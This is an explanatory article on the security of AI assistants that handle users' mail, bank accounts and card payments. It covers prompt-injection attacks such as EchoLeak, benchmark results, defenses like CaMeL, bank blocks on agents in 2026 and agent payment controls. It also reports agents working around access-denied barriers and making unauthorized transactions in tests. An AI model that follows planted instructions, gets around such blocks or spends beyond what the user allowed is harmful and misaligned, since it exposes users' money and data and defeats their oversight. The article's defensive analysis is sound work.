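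An attacker can misuse an assistant's valid credentials without stealing them. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, on a computer that many customers shared. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. Customers could choose where the compiler wrote its debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open that file because the compiler had permission to write in the directory, and the output overwrote the billing records.

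The compiler had permission to write to that file, but the customer did not. Every permission check worked as designed. The compiler used its own authority to carry out the customer's request, and the operating system had no way to distinguish this from the compiler writing for its own purposes. Hardy's remedy was to have the customer pass the permission to write to a file along with the file's name. The compiler would then use the customer's authority for the customer's file and its own authority only for the statistics.

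A mail assistant is a deputy with much wider authority than Hardy's compiler, and anyone who knows the user's address can put text in front of it. It is also easier to confuse. The compiler could identify which words were a file name, but a language model receives the user's request and the contents of the inbox as one stream of text. Prompt injection is possible because the model has to judge from wording and context which parts are instructions.

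In 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Labs found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that can read an employee's email and files. They named the flaw EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how an attacker could exploit it by sending the employee an email, without an account or any access to the company. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could draw on that email while preparing its answer and follow the instructions planted in it. Displaying the answer then sent private information to an outside server, without the employee clicking on anything.

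Microsoft had already built several defenses into Copilot, including a classifier to detect planted instructions, a filter for outside links and limits on which websites the page could load content from. The attack got past all of them. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

EchoLeak also shows why "read-only" can be a misleading label. Copilot needed permission to read email for this attack but not to send it, because the information left through the way the product displayed its answers. A user checking Copilot's list of mail permissions could not have seen that route.

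### How often planted instructions work

The first widely used measurement came from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built simulated email, banking, travel and workplace-chat accounts and wrote 97 tasks for an agent to do in them. They then planted instructions in the data the agent would read, which gave 629 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. For each combination, they checked whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

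The paper's strongest general attack worked against GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, in roughly half of the combinations. A detector that scanned incoming text for injections cut that rate to about 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that the share of tasks the model completed when not under attack fell from about 69% to about 41%.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are two years old. AgentDojo's method also has a problem that still applies, which is that its attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can study a defense and adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defenses and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for many of them.

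The largest test with human attackers was a public competition in the spring of 2025, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The competition offered prizes for making 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios, for example by disclosing private data or making a forbidden payment. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

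That is only about 3% of attempts, but the attackers could keep trying. Zou and colleagues collected the best attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer, so there was little reason then to expect the problem to lessen as models improved.

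Developers have since made models much more resistant to such attacks by training against them. OpenAI trains its models on successful injections found by GPT-Red, an automated attacker it built. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, planted instructions succeeded in 3.77% of GPT-Red's attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, compared with about 0.05% for attacks typed in directly by a user. A month later, OpenAI reported a 0.21% success rate for planted instructions against GPT-6 Astra, about one-eighteenth of the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

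This is a real improvement, but the figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because GPT-Red helped to train it. Gray Swan, a company that specializes in attacking AI systems, ran an outside test with 1,810 attacks collected from its public contests. For GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

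Sending email costs almost nothing, so an attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance reaches 50% after about 18 attempts at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.77%, and after about 330 at GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21%.

Real attempts aren't independent, though. A text that fails against one user's assistant will probably fail against the next, so sending it to a million people may achieve nothing, while one that succeeds may work on a large share of the assistants running the same model until the provider notices and blocks it. An average success rate is a poor measure of this second, more dangerous case. These percentages also don't measure the chance of a breach in ordinary use, where few emails contain an attack and providers add other layers of protection.

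### Separating the user's instructions from everyone else's text

Training makes these attacks succeed less often but doesn't guarantee that they will fail. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried to provide a guarantee by changing the software around the model. Their system, CaMeL, assumes that planted text will sometimes fool the model and limits what can happen when it does. It extends programmer Simon Willison's earlier proposal to split the work between two models.

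Suppose the user writes, "Ask the shop that sold me the television to refund the price difference." CaMeL would handle it roughly like this:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and none of the user's mail. It writes a short program: find the receipt, extract the price and order number, look up today's price, write to the shop.
2. A second model reads the receipt and extracts the details. It has no tools, so if the receipt contains a planted instruction to forward bank statements, the model has no means of doing so.
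3. Ordinary software runs the program. It labels every piece of data with where it came from and who is allowed to see it.
4. Before each action, the software checks those labels against a written policy. If the action breaks the policy, the software blocks it or asks the user.

The first two steps prevent an email from adding a new action to the plan, but the email can still corrupt the details. A planted line could cause the second model to give the attacker's address as the shop's, and the program would then send the refund request to the attacker. The labels are meant to catch this by showing that the address came from the body of an email. The policy can forbid sending anything to such an address without approval. This is close to Hardy's remedy, because the software checks where a request came from as well as whether the agent has permission to carry it out.

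On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defense. "Provable" means that untrusted text cannot change the plan and no action can bypass the policy, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy is good. The drop of seven percentage points seems modest for such a guarantee, although the first version of CaMeL completed only 67%. CaMeL also has to process nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive.

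For a personal assistant, the loss is probably greater than seven points. Every AgentDojo task starts with a request from the user, and the planning model needs one to write its program. A dot that notices a price drop by itself has no such request. The user could supply a standing one, such as "claim refunds when something I bought gets cheaper", but this covers only the errands the user thinks of in advance. CaMeL also struggles when the next step depends on what a message contains, as in "do what my landlord's email asks". To do this, the assistant must take instructions from someone else's text, and no defense can easily distinguish the landlord's legitimate wishes from an impostor's.

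Someone also has to write the policies. In the refund example, the shop's real address comes from an email too, so a strict policy would interrupt the user over an ordinary message. A provider could reduce these interruptions by keeping a list of verified shop addresses, but it would then decide which shops an assistant can write to without asking the user.

CaMeL does not protect the content of an answer either. If planted text makes the second model describe a mediocre hotel as the best in town, the user gets bad advice even though no forbidden action takes place. Merchants have an interest in influencing answers this way, and they can do it without access to the user's accounts.

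CaMeL was designed to stop attackers, but a system like it would also help with some honest mistakes. If the software around OpenClaw's model had enforced a rule against unapproved deletions, compaction could not have erased that rule. CaMeL can't help, though, when the planning model misinterprets the user's request and writes the wrong program, unless the resulting action breaks a policy.

### What narrower scopes can and cannot prevent

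A narrow scope works well against mistakes that require a permission the task does not need. Yue's case is the clearest example, because her request did not require permission to delete. A narrow scope does not prevent mistakes made with the permissions the task does need. An assistant allowed to send one reply can send the wrong reply, or send it to the wrong person with a similar name, and a mail host that enforces the scope perfectly will still deliver it. A narrow scope also cannot make an agent report its actions truthfully, though it limits what the agent could lie about.

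Willison has argued that attacks become dangerous when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. A mail assistant has the first two as soon as it can read the inbox. Withholding `gmail.send` removes the most obvious way to send data out, but a browser provides another, as did Copilot's display of its own answers. The provider has to close all of these routes, and most of them are outside the mail host's control.

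AgentDojo tested a version of this approach in which the agent chose the tools it would need before it read any untrusted text, and lost access to the rest. An agent asked to summarize the inbox would keep the tool for reading mail but lose the one for sending it. This cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to about 7% and, unlike the detector, did not greatly reduce the number of tasks the agent completed. But in 17% of the test cases, removing unnecessary tools could not help, because the tools required for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. The share is likely to be higher for real mailboxes, where even the refund errand requires both reading and sending mail.

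Limits on recipients, like those OpenAI offers its business customers, would stop some attacks that limits on tools don't. They would not stop an attack that causes harm through an approved recipient, such as by cancelling the user's order with an approved shop.

A block also fails if the agent finds a way around it. OpenAI tested how models respond to barriers such as an access-denied error partway through a task. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off outside controls that would plausibly have stopped many of these attempts. Still, a narrowly scoped mail token is this kind of barrier. An agent that also has a browser and the user's saved password can sign in to the same mailbox through its website, where the token's scope does not apply.

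## US banks and agents that log in with customers' passwords

An agent that logs in to a bank's website with a customer's saved password has access to the customer's money as well as their data. In October 2026, several of the largest US banks and brokers said they were blocking or restricting agents that tried to log in this way.

### The blocks of October 2026

JPMorgan Chase acted first. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on a 13 October earnings call that letting in "just any outside agent" would be too risky for clients and the bank (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). A spokesperson described the policy more narrowly, saying that JPMorgan blocks third-party agents that try to access accounts with customers' banking credentials but supports data sharing that customers authorize through open-banking providers. These providers, such as Plaid, pass account data from banks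 to apps.

Bank of America told CNBC the next day that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorizes. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reported that interview on 19 October, along with a similar policy at Citi. Citi does not let third-party agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms, though customers can give certain open-banking providers read-only access.

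In the same week that JPMorgan disclosed its block, Charles Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said on an earnings call that the broker was blocking unauthorized agents that tried to log in for clients. Cohen (2026), in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*, dates the call to 15 October, while the Chinese news agency 财联社, in *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026), dates it to 14 October.

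These statements are all on the record, but the more alarming claims, published on 22 October, rest mostly on unnamed sources. Mills (2026) reported in Axios's *Scoop* that major banks were finding third-party agents inside customer accounts, generally with the customer's permission and login details. People familiar with the matter said some agents had contacted call centers or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. Unnamed sources also said that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking agents. A spokesperson for the bank said on the record that it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. Both could be true, since a bank can block agents before any of them cause trouble.

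The claim that agents exceeded their instructions is hard to assess. Mills's sources also said that many banks can't tell whether a user directed an agent's actions, so these banks would know that an agent had exceeded its instructions only if the customer complained. An agent that phones a call center may look out of control to the bank when its user told it to sort out a disputed charge. OpenAI's own tests are better evidence that agents can exceed their instructions. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized transactions in a few percent of test tasks designed to provoke errors.

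Wurster gave the only public figure on how often agents try to log in. At a conference on 28 October, he said Schwab might see "a particular AI agent" try 30, 40 or 50 times a week. That is very few for a firm holding $13.3 trillion of client assets, and Wurster concluded that not many clients want to give agents their credentials. He may be right, but the figure leaves out any attempts by agents that Schwab mistook for customers.

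### Why a shared password gives away so much

An agent checking whether a user's rent has gone out this month needs to read only one transaction. With the user's password, it can also read years of statements, pay someone new, order a card or change the phone number to which the bank sends security codes. Many banks ask for a one-time code before the riskier actions, but this gives little protection if the agent can read the mailbox where the code arrives.

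The user gave permission in a conversation with the assistant's provider that did not include the bank. The bank receives only a correct username and password, followed by a series of clicks. If a $2,000 transfer to an unfamiliar account follows, the user may have asked for it, the agent may have misunderstood a request, or a planted instruction in an email may have triggered it. The bank's records could look the same in all three cases. A user who wants the agent to look at the account but never pay anyone cannot attach that limit to a password.

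Banks can look for indirect signs of an agent, such as a login from a data center instead of the customer's phone. Muse, dots and Instinct may log in this way because they all run in the cloud. At best, such signs distinguish software from people, but they do not show whose software it is or whether the customer agreed to it. An unnamed bank executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell agents apart, and to tell an authorized agent from one that had gained access without permission. Criminals with stolen passwords also use automated logins, so a bank that accepted any login resembling a personal assistant's would probably let in some thieves.

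Shared passwords also make it harder to revoke access. A bank can cancel one app's token without affecting anything else, but to shut out an agent that has the password, the customer has to realize the password needs changing and then change it.

### What password managers change

On 2 December 2026, seven weeks after JPMorgan's announcement, dots became able to sign in to websites with ChatGPT's Password Manager or 1Password (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

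1Password keeps the password from the model, so an attacker who hijacks the dot can misuse its open session but can't get the model to reveal the password. A stolen password would work from any computer until the customer changed it. 1Password's approval step also notifies the user when the dot is about to enter the bank's website, and the ChatGPT app's new activity view lets the user watch the dot work and stop it.

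Even when a password manager hides the password from the model, the bank still cannot tell the agent from the customer. This arrangement arguably respects the advice of a Chase spokesperson, who told Mills that customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone. But it does not satisfy most banks' guidelines, which, as Mills describes them, require customers to log in to their accounts themselves.

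OpenAI requires the user to take over for a money transfer or a password change, which would address some of the banks' concerns. But a bank can't confirm that the visitor is a dot, and another company's agent might have no such rule.

A bank could rely on a provider's limits only if agents identified themselves. Meta told Hong in October that it was developing a standard for this, called Poppy, with the customer-service company Sierra. According to Sierra, it covers how a personal agent identifies itself, gets the customer's permission and works with a company. If banks adopted it, agents could act as the customer's delegates instead of impersonating the customer. But a bank can more easily refuse an agent it can identify, so a provider whose agents now log in unnoticed has some reason to delay adopting the standard.

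### Read-only data and connections that the bank controls

Banks have been more willing to let agents view accounts than act on them. Mills reports that most have authorized the same read-only access for agents that they already give budgeting apps such as Quicken, or are moving toward it.

ChatGPT has had this kind of access since 15 May 2026, when OpenAI released a preview of a personal finance feature to US subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. Users link their accounts through Plaid, which supports more than 12,000 institutions. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to see your bank account* reports that ChatGPT can see balances, transactions, investments and debts, but cannot see full account numbers or change anything. Hiding the account numbers is a useful precaution because in the US, someone with an account number and the bank's routing number can often set up a payment from the account.

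OpenAI removes the synced data within 30 days after the user disconnects an account. The user can delete ChatGPT's financial memories, such as a plan to buy a house, on a separate page. This is clearer than what Claire Vo encountered with Instinct, though a month is a long time to keep bank records after the user has withdrawn permission.

Read-only access protects users' money much better than their privacy. The Next Web points out that ChatGPT carries advertising and, unlike a human financial adviser, has no legal duty to act in the client's best interest. OpenAI says it does not build audience segments from conversations. Users have to trust that claim, because neither the bank nor Plaid can see what happens to the data inside ChatGPT.

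Schwab has gone further and built its own connection. Outside AI models connect to Schwab through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, the open standard that ChatGPT also uses for custom tools. Schwab handles the sign-in and decides what the server offers. According to 财联社, a model can retrieve account balances and investment research through the server but cannot make transfers. Cohen quotes Wurster as saying that Schwab does not let language models move money "because we think there is too much risk there".

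A ban on moving money out of an account does not remove all the financial risk, because a bad trade can still lose a great deal. A thief would, however, find it harder to profit from a trade than from a transfer. Wurster also said that some clients trade through language models and programming interfaces, and that this is growing. Schwab gives Claude for Financial Advisors, an Anthropic product for professionals, read-only access.

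The German bank Scalable Capital set similar limits in August 2026, when it opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Hong reports that the assistants can analyze portfolios, set up savings plans and place trades that the user approves, but cannot make payments or withdraw money. Robinhood, by contrast, lets agents trade and make card purchases without approval for each transaction.

| Route into the account | Who the bank sees | What the agent can do | Who enforces the limits |
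|---|---|---|---|
| Password given to the agent | The customer | Almost anything the customer can | The provider, if anyone |
| Password manager with a dot | The customer | The same, except actions OpenAI reserves for the user | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT's finance feature | A data connection through Plaid | Read account data | The bank and Plaid |
| Schwab's MCP server | An approved AI connection | Read balances and research, but not move money | Schwab |

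The last two routes are enough for many of the tasks that providers advertise. For example, a user with $20,000 in a checking account at the US average rate of about 0.1% earns $20 a year, but would earn $800 at 4%. A read-only assistant can notice this, find a better account and explain how to switch, leaving the user to make one transfer.

An assistant that continuously moved money between checking and an interest-earning account, keeping just enough in checking to cover the week's bills, would need standing authority to make transfers. Some banks might reasonably allow this between accounts in the customer's own name, since a mistake would be easier to reverse than a payment to a stranger. Schwab's ban, as Wurster described it, makes no exception for these transfers.

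### The unfinished US open-banking rule

Section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act requires financial institutions to give consumers certain account data on request, subject to rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* says that the CFPB finalized a rule in October 2024, with implementation originally due to begin in April 2026. The rule required banks to share data with third parties that a customer had authorized, without charging those third parties. Banks sued, arguing that the CFPB had exceeded its authority.

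Under new leadership, the CFPB reopened the rule in August 2025 with a notice titled *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration*. It first planned to make changes quickly through an interim rule. In January 2026 it returned to the slower process of proposing a full rewrite and taking public comments, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026).

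By 6 August 2026, the CFPB had sent its proposal to the White House for review, usually one of the last steps before publication. According to *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor, such reviews ordinarily take no more than 90 days, which would put the end of this one no later than early November. The text was not public as of mid-August. In *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, Berry (2026) reported that experts expected either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on what the proposal said about fees.

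The fees could affect assistants significantly. In June, the CFPB was considering letting banks charge for requests beyond a certain number of free ones, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). A budgeting app that updates once a day might stay under such a limit, but an assistant that watches an account for unusual charges makes many more requests. Its provider would have to pay the fees, pass them on or check less often.

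It is also unsettled who may ask for the data. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* quotes the statute as covering consumers and their "agents, trustees, or representatives", and the 2025 notice invited comments on how far that extends. Congress was presumably thinking of people and companies when it wrote "agents". A provider such as OpenAI might qualify as a customer's representative, but it would be a stretch to say the software itself does.

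Even a generous rule under Section 1033 would probably not force banks to accept agents that log in with passwords. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open banking regulation in 2026* (2026) explains that the section covers access to data, which is typically read-only, although third parties can use some of that data to initiate payments. A bank that blocks an agent's login but shares the same data through Plaid can plausibly argue that it has given customers what the law requires. That argument would be weaker if the bank charged more for the data than most assistant providers could afford.

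### Security, liability and competition

Banks have a strong security reason to block agents that log in with a customer's password. The bank can't identify the agent, limit what it does or check what the customer asked for, and Dimon warned that there could be thousands of such agents. Hong also cites a Cloud Security Alliance note about criminals who allegedly used three open-source agents to break into at least 27 organizations and take more than 600,000 card records. That campaign supports the blocks less strongly, because no customer had authorized those agents and they did not depend on banks admitting personal assistants.

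Bank of America's concerns are mainly about liability and records. It wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and according to Albu it is working with agent providers to prevent cases where customers can't trace funds an agent has moved. The US has no federal law that fully settles who pays for an agent's mistakes. Dimon said that customers who authorize an outside agent must take responsibility for that decision. If customers bore the whole loss, a bank would have less reason to block their agents for its own protection, but it would still have to handle the disputes.

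Banks also have money at stake. In September, before the blocks, Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned that AI assistants could move households' idle cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. Albu reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on those deposits would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined earnings. Sløk was worried about how banks would fund their lending, and did not accuse them of using security as a pretext.

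*Jamie Dimon Warns Savers Off the AI Bots That Threaten Bank Profits* (2026), an unsigned article in the newsletter The Business Index, came closer to that accusation by asking whether Dimon's warning was a public service announcement or "a very well-paid bodyguard". The banks' own statements give critics some support. Albu writes that US lenders were telling regulators about the risk to deposits around the time they announced the restrictions.

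Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charles Scharf, said on 13 October that the fear about deposits was completely exaggerated, because customers who want a higher rate have long been able to switch quickly online, according to 财联社. If Scharf is right, blocking agents saves the banks little, which makes the security explanation more believable. But people leave a great deal of money in accounts that pay no interest even though switching is easy, so an assistant that switched for them might well change that.

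Schwab has a more direct conflict of interest. It introduced its own AI assistant, Charley, in late September, a few weeks before it disclosed that it was blocking other companies' agents. Its shares had fallen more than 6% in one session on fears about Muse, so investors evidently saw outside assistants as competition. But Schwab also built an MCP server for its rivals, which it probably wouldn't have done if it only wanted to keep them out.

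JPMorgan's fees raise a similar concern. Columbia Gorge News reported that in 2025 the bank proposed charging data companies such as Plaid for access to its customers' data. It later reached agreements involving fees with some of them, according to PYMNTS's *Data Aggregators Push Secure Access as Rule 1033 Rewrite Looms*. Secure connections are expensive to build and maintain, as banks argue, but a bank that blocks free access and sets the price of approved access has a lot of influence over which assistants its customers can use.

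A bank can refuse to let an assistant pay a customer's electricity bill from a checking account, even if the customer understands the risks, trusts the assistant and wants it to make the payment. Shops and airlines have blocked agents too, and Amazon has taken its dispute with the AI company Perplexity to court. Financial services attorneys cited in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* say that the growing use of agents for financial transactions may strain existing consumer protection laws and could lead to lawsuits.

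Blocking password logins by agents seems justified for now, because banks can't tell a careful assistant from a thief. That reason wouldn't apply to an agent that identified itself and carried proof of what its user had allowed. If a bank blocked such an agent but let its own assistant do the same task, security would not be a good enough reason.

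## Card payments with approval of each purchase or a spending limit

An agent that a bank has blocked from its website can still spend the customer's money by card, because a card payment starts at the shop and does not require signing in to the bank. Giving an agent a card number is risky, however, because anyone who has the number can try to spend up to the credit limit. Two products launched in 2026 reduce this risk. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet requires the user to approve every purchase. Robinhood, a US broker that also offers a credit card, lets an agent buy things on its own within a monthly limit.

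### How a ChatGPT Wallet purchase works

OpenAI launched the wallet on 13 November 2026 for adult US subscribers to its Pro plan. Suppose a user asks a dot to buy a pair of running shoes for about $80. Based on the accounts in Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card*, and Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, the purchase goes like this:

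1. **Card.** The user adds a US-issued Visa, Mastercard or American Express card. This happens only once.
2. **Shopping.** The dot finds the shoes and takes the order as far as the shop's checkout.
3. **Review.** The user sees the items, the total and the card that will pay.
4. **Security check.** The user approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or something similar, and OpenAI keeps a record of what the user allowed.
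5. **Payment token.** The card network issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.
6. **Payment.** The shop charges the substitute number as it would any card, and the charge appears on the user's real card.

Neither the dot nor the shop sees the real card number, so neither can leak it. The user keeps the card's rewards and its protections for eligible disputes.

Unlike a question in the chat, the security check requires the user's face, so a model cannot complete it by misreporting that the user said yes. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra made some unauthorized transactions even with written instructions about when to ask. A check outside the model should stop most such errors, provided the user reads the screen.

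OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes ChatGPT Wallet as the first wallet that both hides the real card from agents and requires a security check for every purchase. The claim to be first depends mostly on the security check, because Muse could already pay with single-use card numbers from Stripe's Link.

Adding the card is the most complex step. Under Visa's developer guide for companies building shopping agents, the company sends the card number to Visa once and stores only a reference to the resulting token. The cardholder's bank may then ask for proof of identity. Finally, the user's phone or computer creates a passkey, a cryptographic key that stays on the device and that the user unlocks with a fingerprint or face. If this last step fails, the company cannot set up purchases for that user unless Visa has approved an exception.

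According to the guide, one way a bank can check identity is to email a one-time code. Someone who had stolen the card number and hijacked an assistant that reads the user's email might therefore be able to register the card on another device. A code in the bank's app would be safer for people who have connected an agent to their inbox.

### Instant Checkout, OpenAI's earlier attempt

OpenAI had tried a simpler version a year before. Instant Checkout, launched in September 2025, let people in the US buy from participating merchants without leaving ChatGPT. According to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026), users confirmed the shipping details and paid in the app, and the retailer handled delivery, returns and support. Users had to agree explicitly to each step. Fortune (2025) wrote that it was easy to imagine users later authorizing ChatGPT to buy things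 without checking with them first.

Few merchants joined OpenAI's Instant Checkout. Shopify, which runs online shops for a very large number of businesses, was a launch partner, but its president said on 3 March 2026 that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools of any kind, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reported a Walmart executive's statement that the conversion rate was three times lower for purchases completed inside ChatGPT than for those where ChatGPT sent the shopper to Walmart's website. OpenAI scaled the feature back in March 2026 to focus on helping people find products, and left checkout to merchants.

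ChatGPT Wallet avoids one cause of that failure. Instant Checkout worked only with merchants who had set it up, whereas a payment token goes through the card form a shop already has. But the shop still has to let the agent reach the form. OpenAI warns that some websites may unintentionally block agents and that fraud filters may decline legitimate purchases. It asks shops to recognize Web Bot Auth, a method of signing automated requests so that a site can verify who sent them. Pogorelec concludes that merchants will have to make most of the adjustments.

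Some merchants don't want to sell to agents, and an agent can't buy from a shop that blocks it, even with the user's approval and a valid token. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that United Airlines announced restrictions on agents in the week of the launch, and that Amazon had by then moved to block Muse from shopping on its site.

### Robinhood's card for agents

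Robinhood opened its credit card to agents on 27 May 2026. The customer connects an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT to Robinhood's Model Context Protocol server and creates a virtual card, a separate card number that charges the customer's existing account. Robinhood doesn't find products or navigate the shop's website, so the agent has to reach the checkout with its own tools, then fetch the card number and enter it.

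Robinhood's support page *Agentic Credit Card* lists two settings, approval of each purchase and a monthly limit. If the customer requires approval, Robinhood sends a request to its banking app for each purchase. A customer who turns approval off must set a limit. The agent can read these settings, the card number and the card's purchase history, but cannot access the rest of the customer's Robinhood account. The customer changes the settings in the app and can delete the card at any time.

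Fortune (2026) describes optional alerts for purchases over a chosen amount, and The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money* says customers can require approval only above a certain amount. An approval threshold would be useful, but the support page does not list one, so it is safer to assume that approval is either on or off. The page also does not mention a cap on a single purchase, a list of permitted shops or a restriction by category.

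Robinhood (2026) advertised the card with the examples of a customer who tells an agent to buy a new sneaker release if it drops below $300 and another who asks for a dog toy for no more than $30. Like Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent to wait, these price ceilings exist only as instructions to the agent. If the monthly limit is $500 and the agent misreads a price, the card will pay $450 for the dog toy.

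The two products differ in several other ways:

| | ChatGPT Wallet | Robinhood's card, approval off |
|---|---|---|
| User's involvement | Reviews and approves each purchase | Sets a monthly limit in advance |
| What the agent pays with | A token issued after approval | A virtual card number it can fetch again |
| Most the agent can spend alone | Nothing | The monthly limit |
| Purchases while the user is asleep | No | Yes |
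| Agents that can use it | OpenAI's | Many, including Claude and ChatGPT |

The reusable number gives an attacker more to steal. If planted text on a website gets the agent to paste the card number into a form, the thief could shop with it until the customer notices, up to the rest of the month's limit. The customer's main card would be unaffected.

Robinhood's two agent products have opposite defaults. Card customers must opt in to approving purchases. Trading customers approve each order by default, though they will be able to let an agent trade alone from a separately funded account, according to PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026). The difference is defensible because a bad trade can cost more than a bad purchase, but many people keep the default setting.

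### What a payment token can enforce

Card networks can apply more specific controls than a monthly limit. Visa announced a programme for agents, Intelligent Commerce, in which a user's instruction becomes conditions that Visa checks. Mastercard has a comparable programme, Agent Pay, which also issues tokens for registered agents.

In Visa's outline, the user first uses a passkey to approve an instruction, such as to buy a particular pair of shoes. The agent then asks Visa for payment credentials for a specific amount at a specific shop, and Visa checks this request against the instruction. When the shop asks for the money, Visa checks the shop's request against the credentials it issued. The first check should stop an agent with permission to spend $80 from getting credentials for $800, and the second should stop a shop from charging $800 on credentials issued for $80. Each token is also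 tied to one agent, so a thief who copied it could not simply use it elsewhere.

Users can preset dollar limits, merchant categories or approval prompts, and Visa's network holds those settings, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*. This is a considerable improvement on giving the assistant a card number because the limit applies even if the model has been fooled. Visa describes some of these features as still in development, and they may not be available in every country.

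However, a card network knows fairly little about a purchase. An ordinary payment request gives the amount, the shop and the shop's line of business, but usually not the contents of the basket. Some of the user's wishes translate into rules that a network can check, and others don't:

| The user's wish | Can the network check it? |
|---|---|
| Only my dot may use this | Yes, if the agent is registered |
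| No more than $80 | Yes |
| Only from this shop | Yes, if the network can match the shop to its payment account |
| Only groceries | Partly, since the category describes the shop and not the goods |
| Only this week | Yes, through an expiry date |
| Size 9, in black, new | No |
| No minimum contract | No |

Checking that a payment is going to the intended shop is difficult because the agent identifies a website by its name and address, while the payment request contains an identifier from the shop's bank. Visa acknowledges that something has to link the two. Legitimate purchases will fail if the matching is too strict, but loose matching may let a fraudulent shop pass for the intended one.

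Restricting purchases by category leaves a bigger gap. A permission for groceries also covers the gift cards a supermarket sells, which a thief can easily turn into money. A large marketplace sells almost everything under one or a few categories. At these shops, only the limit on the amount constrains the agent much.

In an example from Cybersource's *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide*, a customer gives the agent a list of back-to-school supplies and a maximum total. The network can enforce the total, but it relies on the model to buy the listed items and on the customer to check them on delivery. Signed mandates, such as those in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, are intended to record the items as well.

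### The arithmetic of spending limits

How much can a user lose when an agent buys alone? Suppose each purchase can cost at most *c*, the agent makes *n* bad purchases before the user notices, and the budget for the period is *B*. The loss is then at most

min(*B*, *n* × *c*).

With only a $50 cap on each purchase, an assistant could make ten bad purchases in a month and spend $500. Adding a monthly budget of $200 would limit the total to $200.

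A monthly budget usually refills on a fixed date. If the agent spends $200 on 31 January and another $200 on 1 February, the user loses $400 in two days without the agent ever exceeding its limit. In general, if the budget refills *r* times before the user notices, the maximum is

min((*r* + 1) × *B*, *n* × *c*).

With one refill, that is $400, the smaller of $400 and $500. A rolling limit, which counts spending over the previous 30 days at every purchase, would have kept the two-day loss to $200. It would not help a user who doesn't check the statement for three months.

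| Controls | Most that ten bad purchases can cost |
|---|---|
| $50 per purchase, no budget | $500 |
| $200 a month, no cap per purchase | $200, or $400 across a month's end |
| Both | $200, or $400 across a month's end |
| Budget of $200 that never refills | $200 |

In this example, ten purchases are enough to exhaust the budget even with a per-purchase cap, so the cap helps only if the user notices the problem before the fourth purchase. After two bad purchases, a user with both controls has lost at most $100, while a user with only the monthly limit may have lost all $200 on the first. According to its support page, Robinhood's card gives the customer only the monthly limit.

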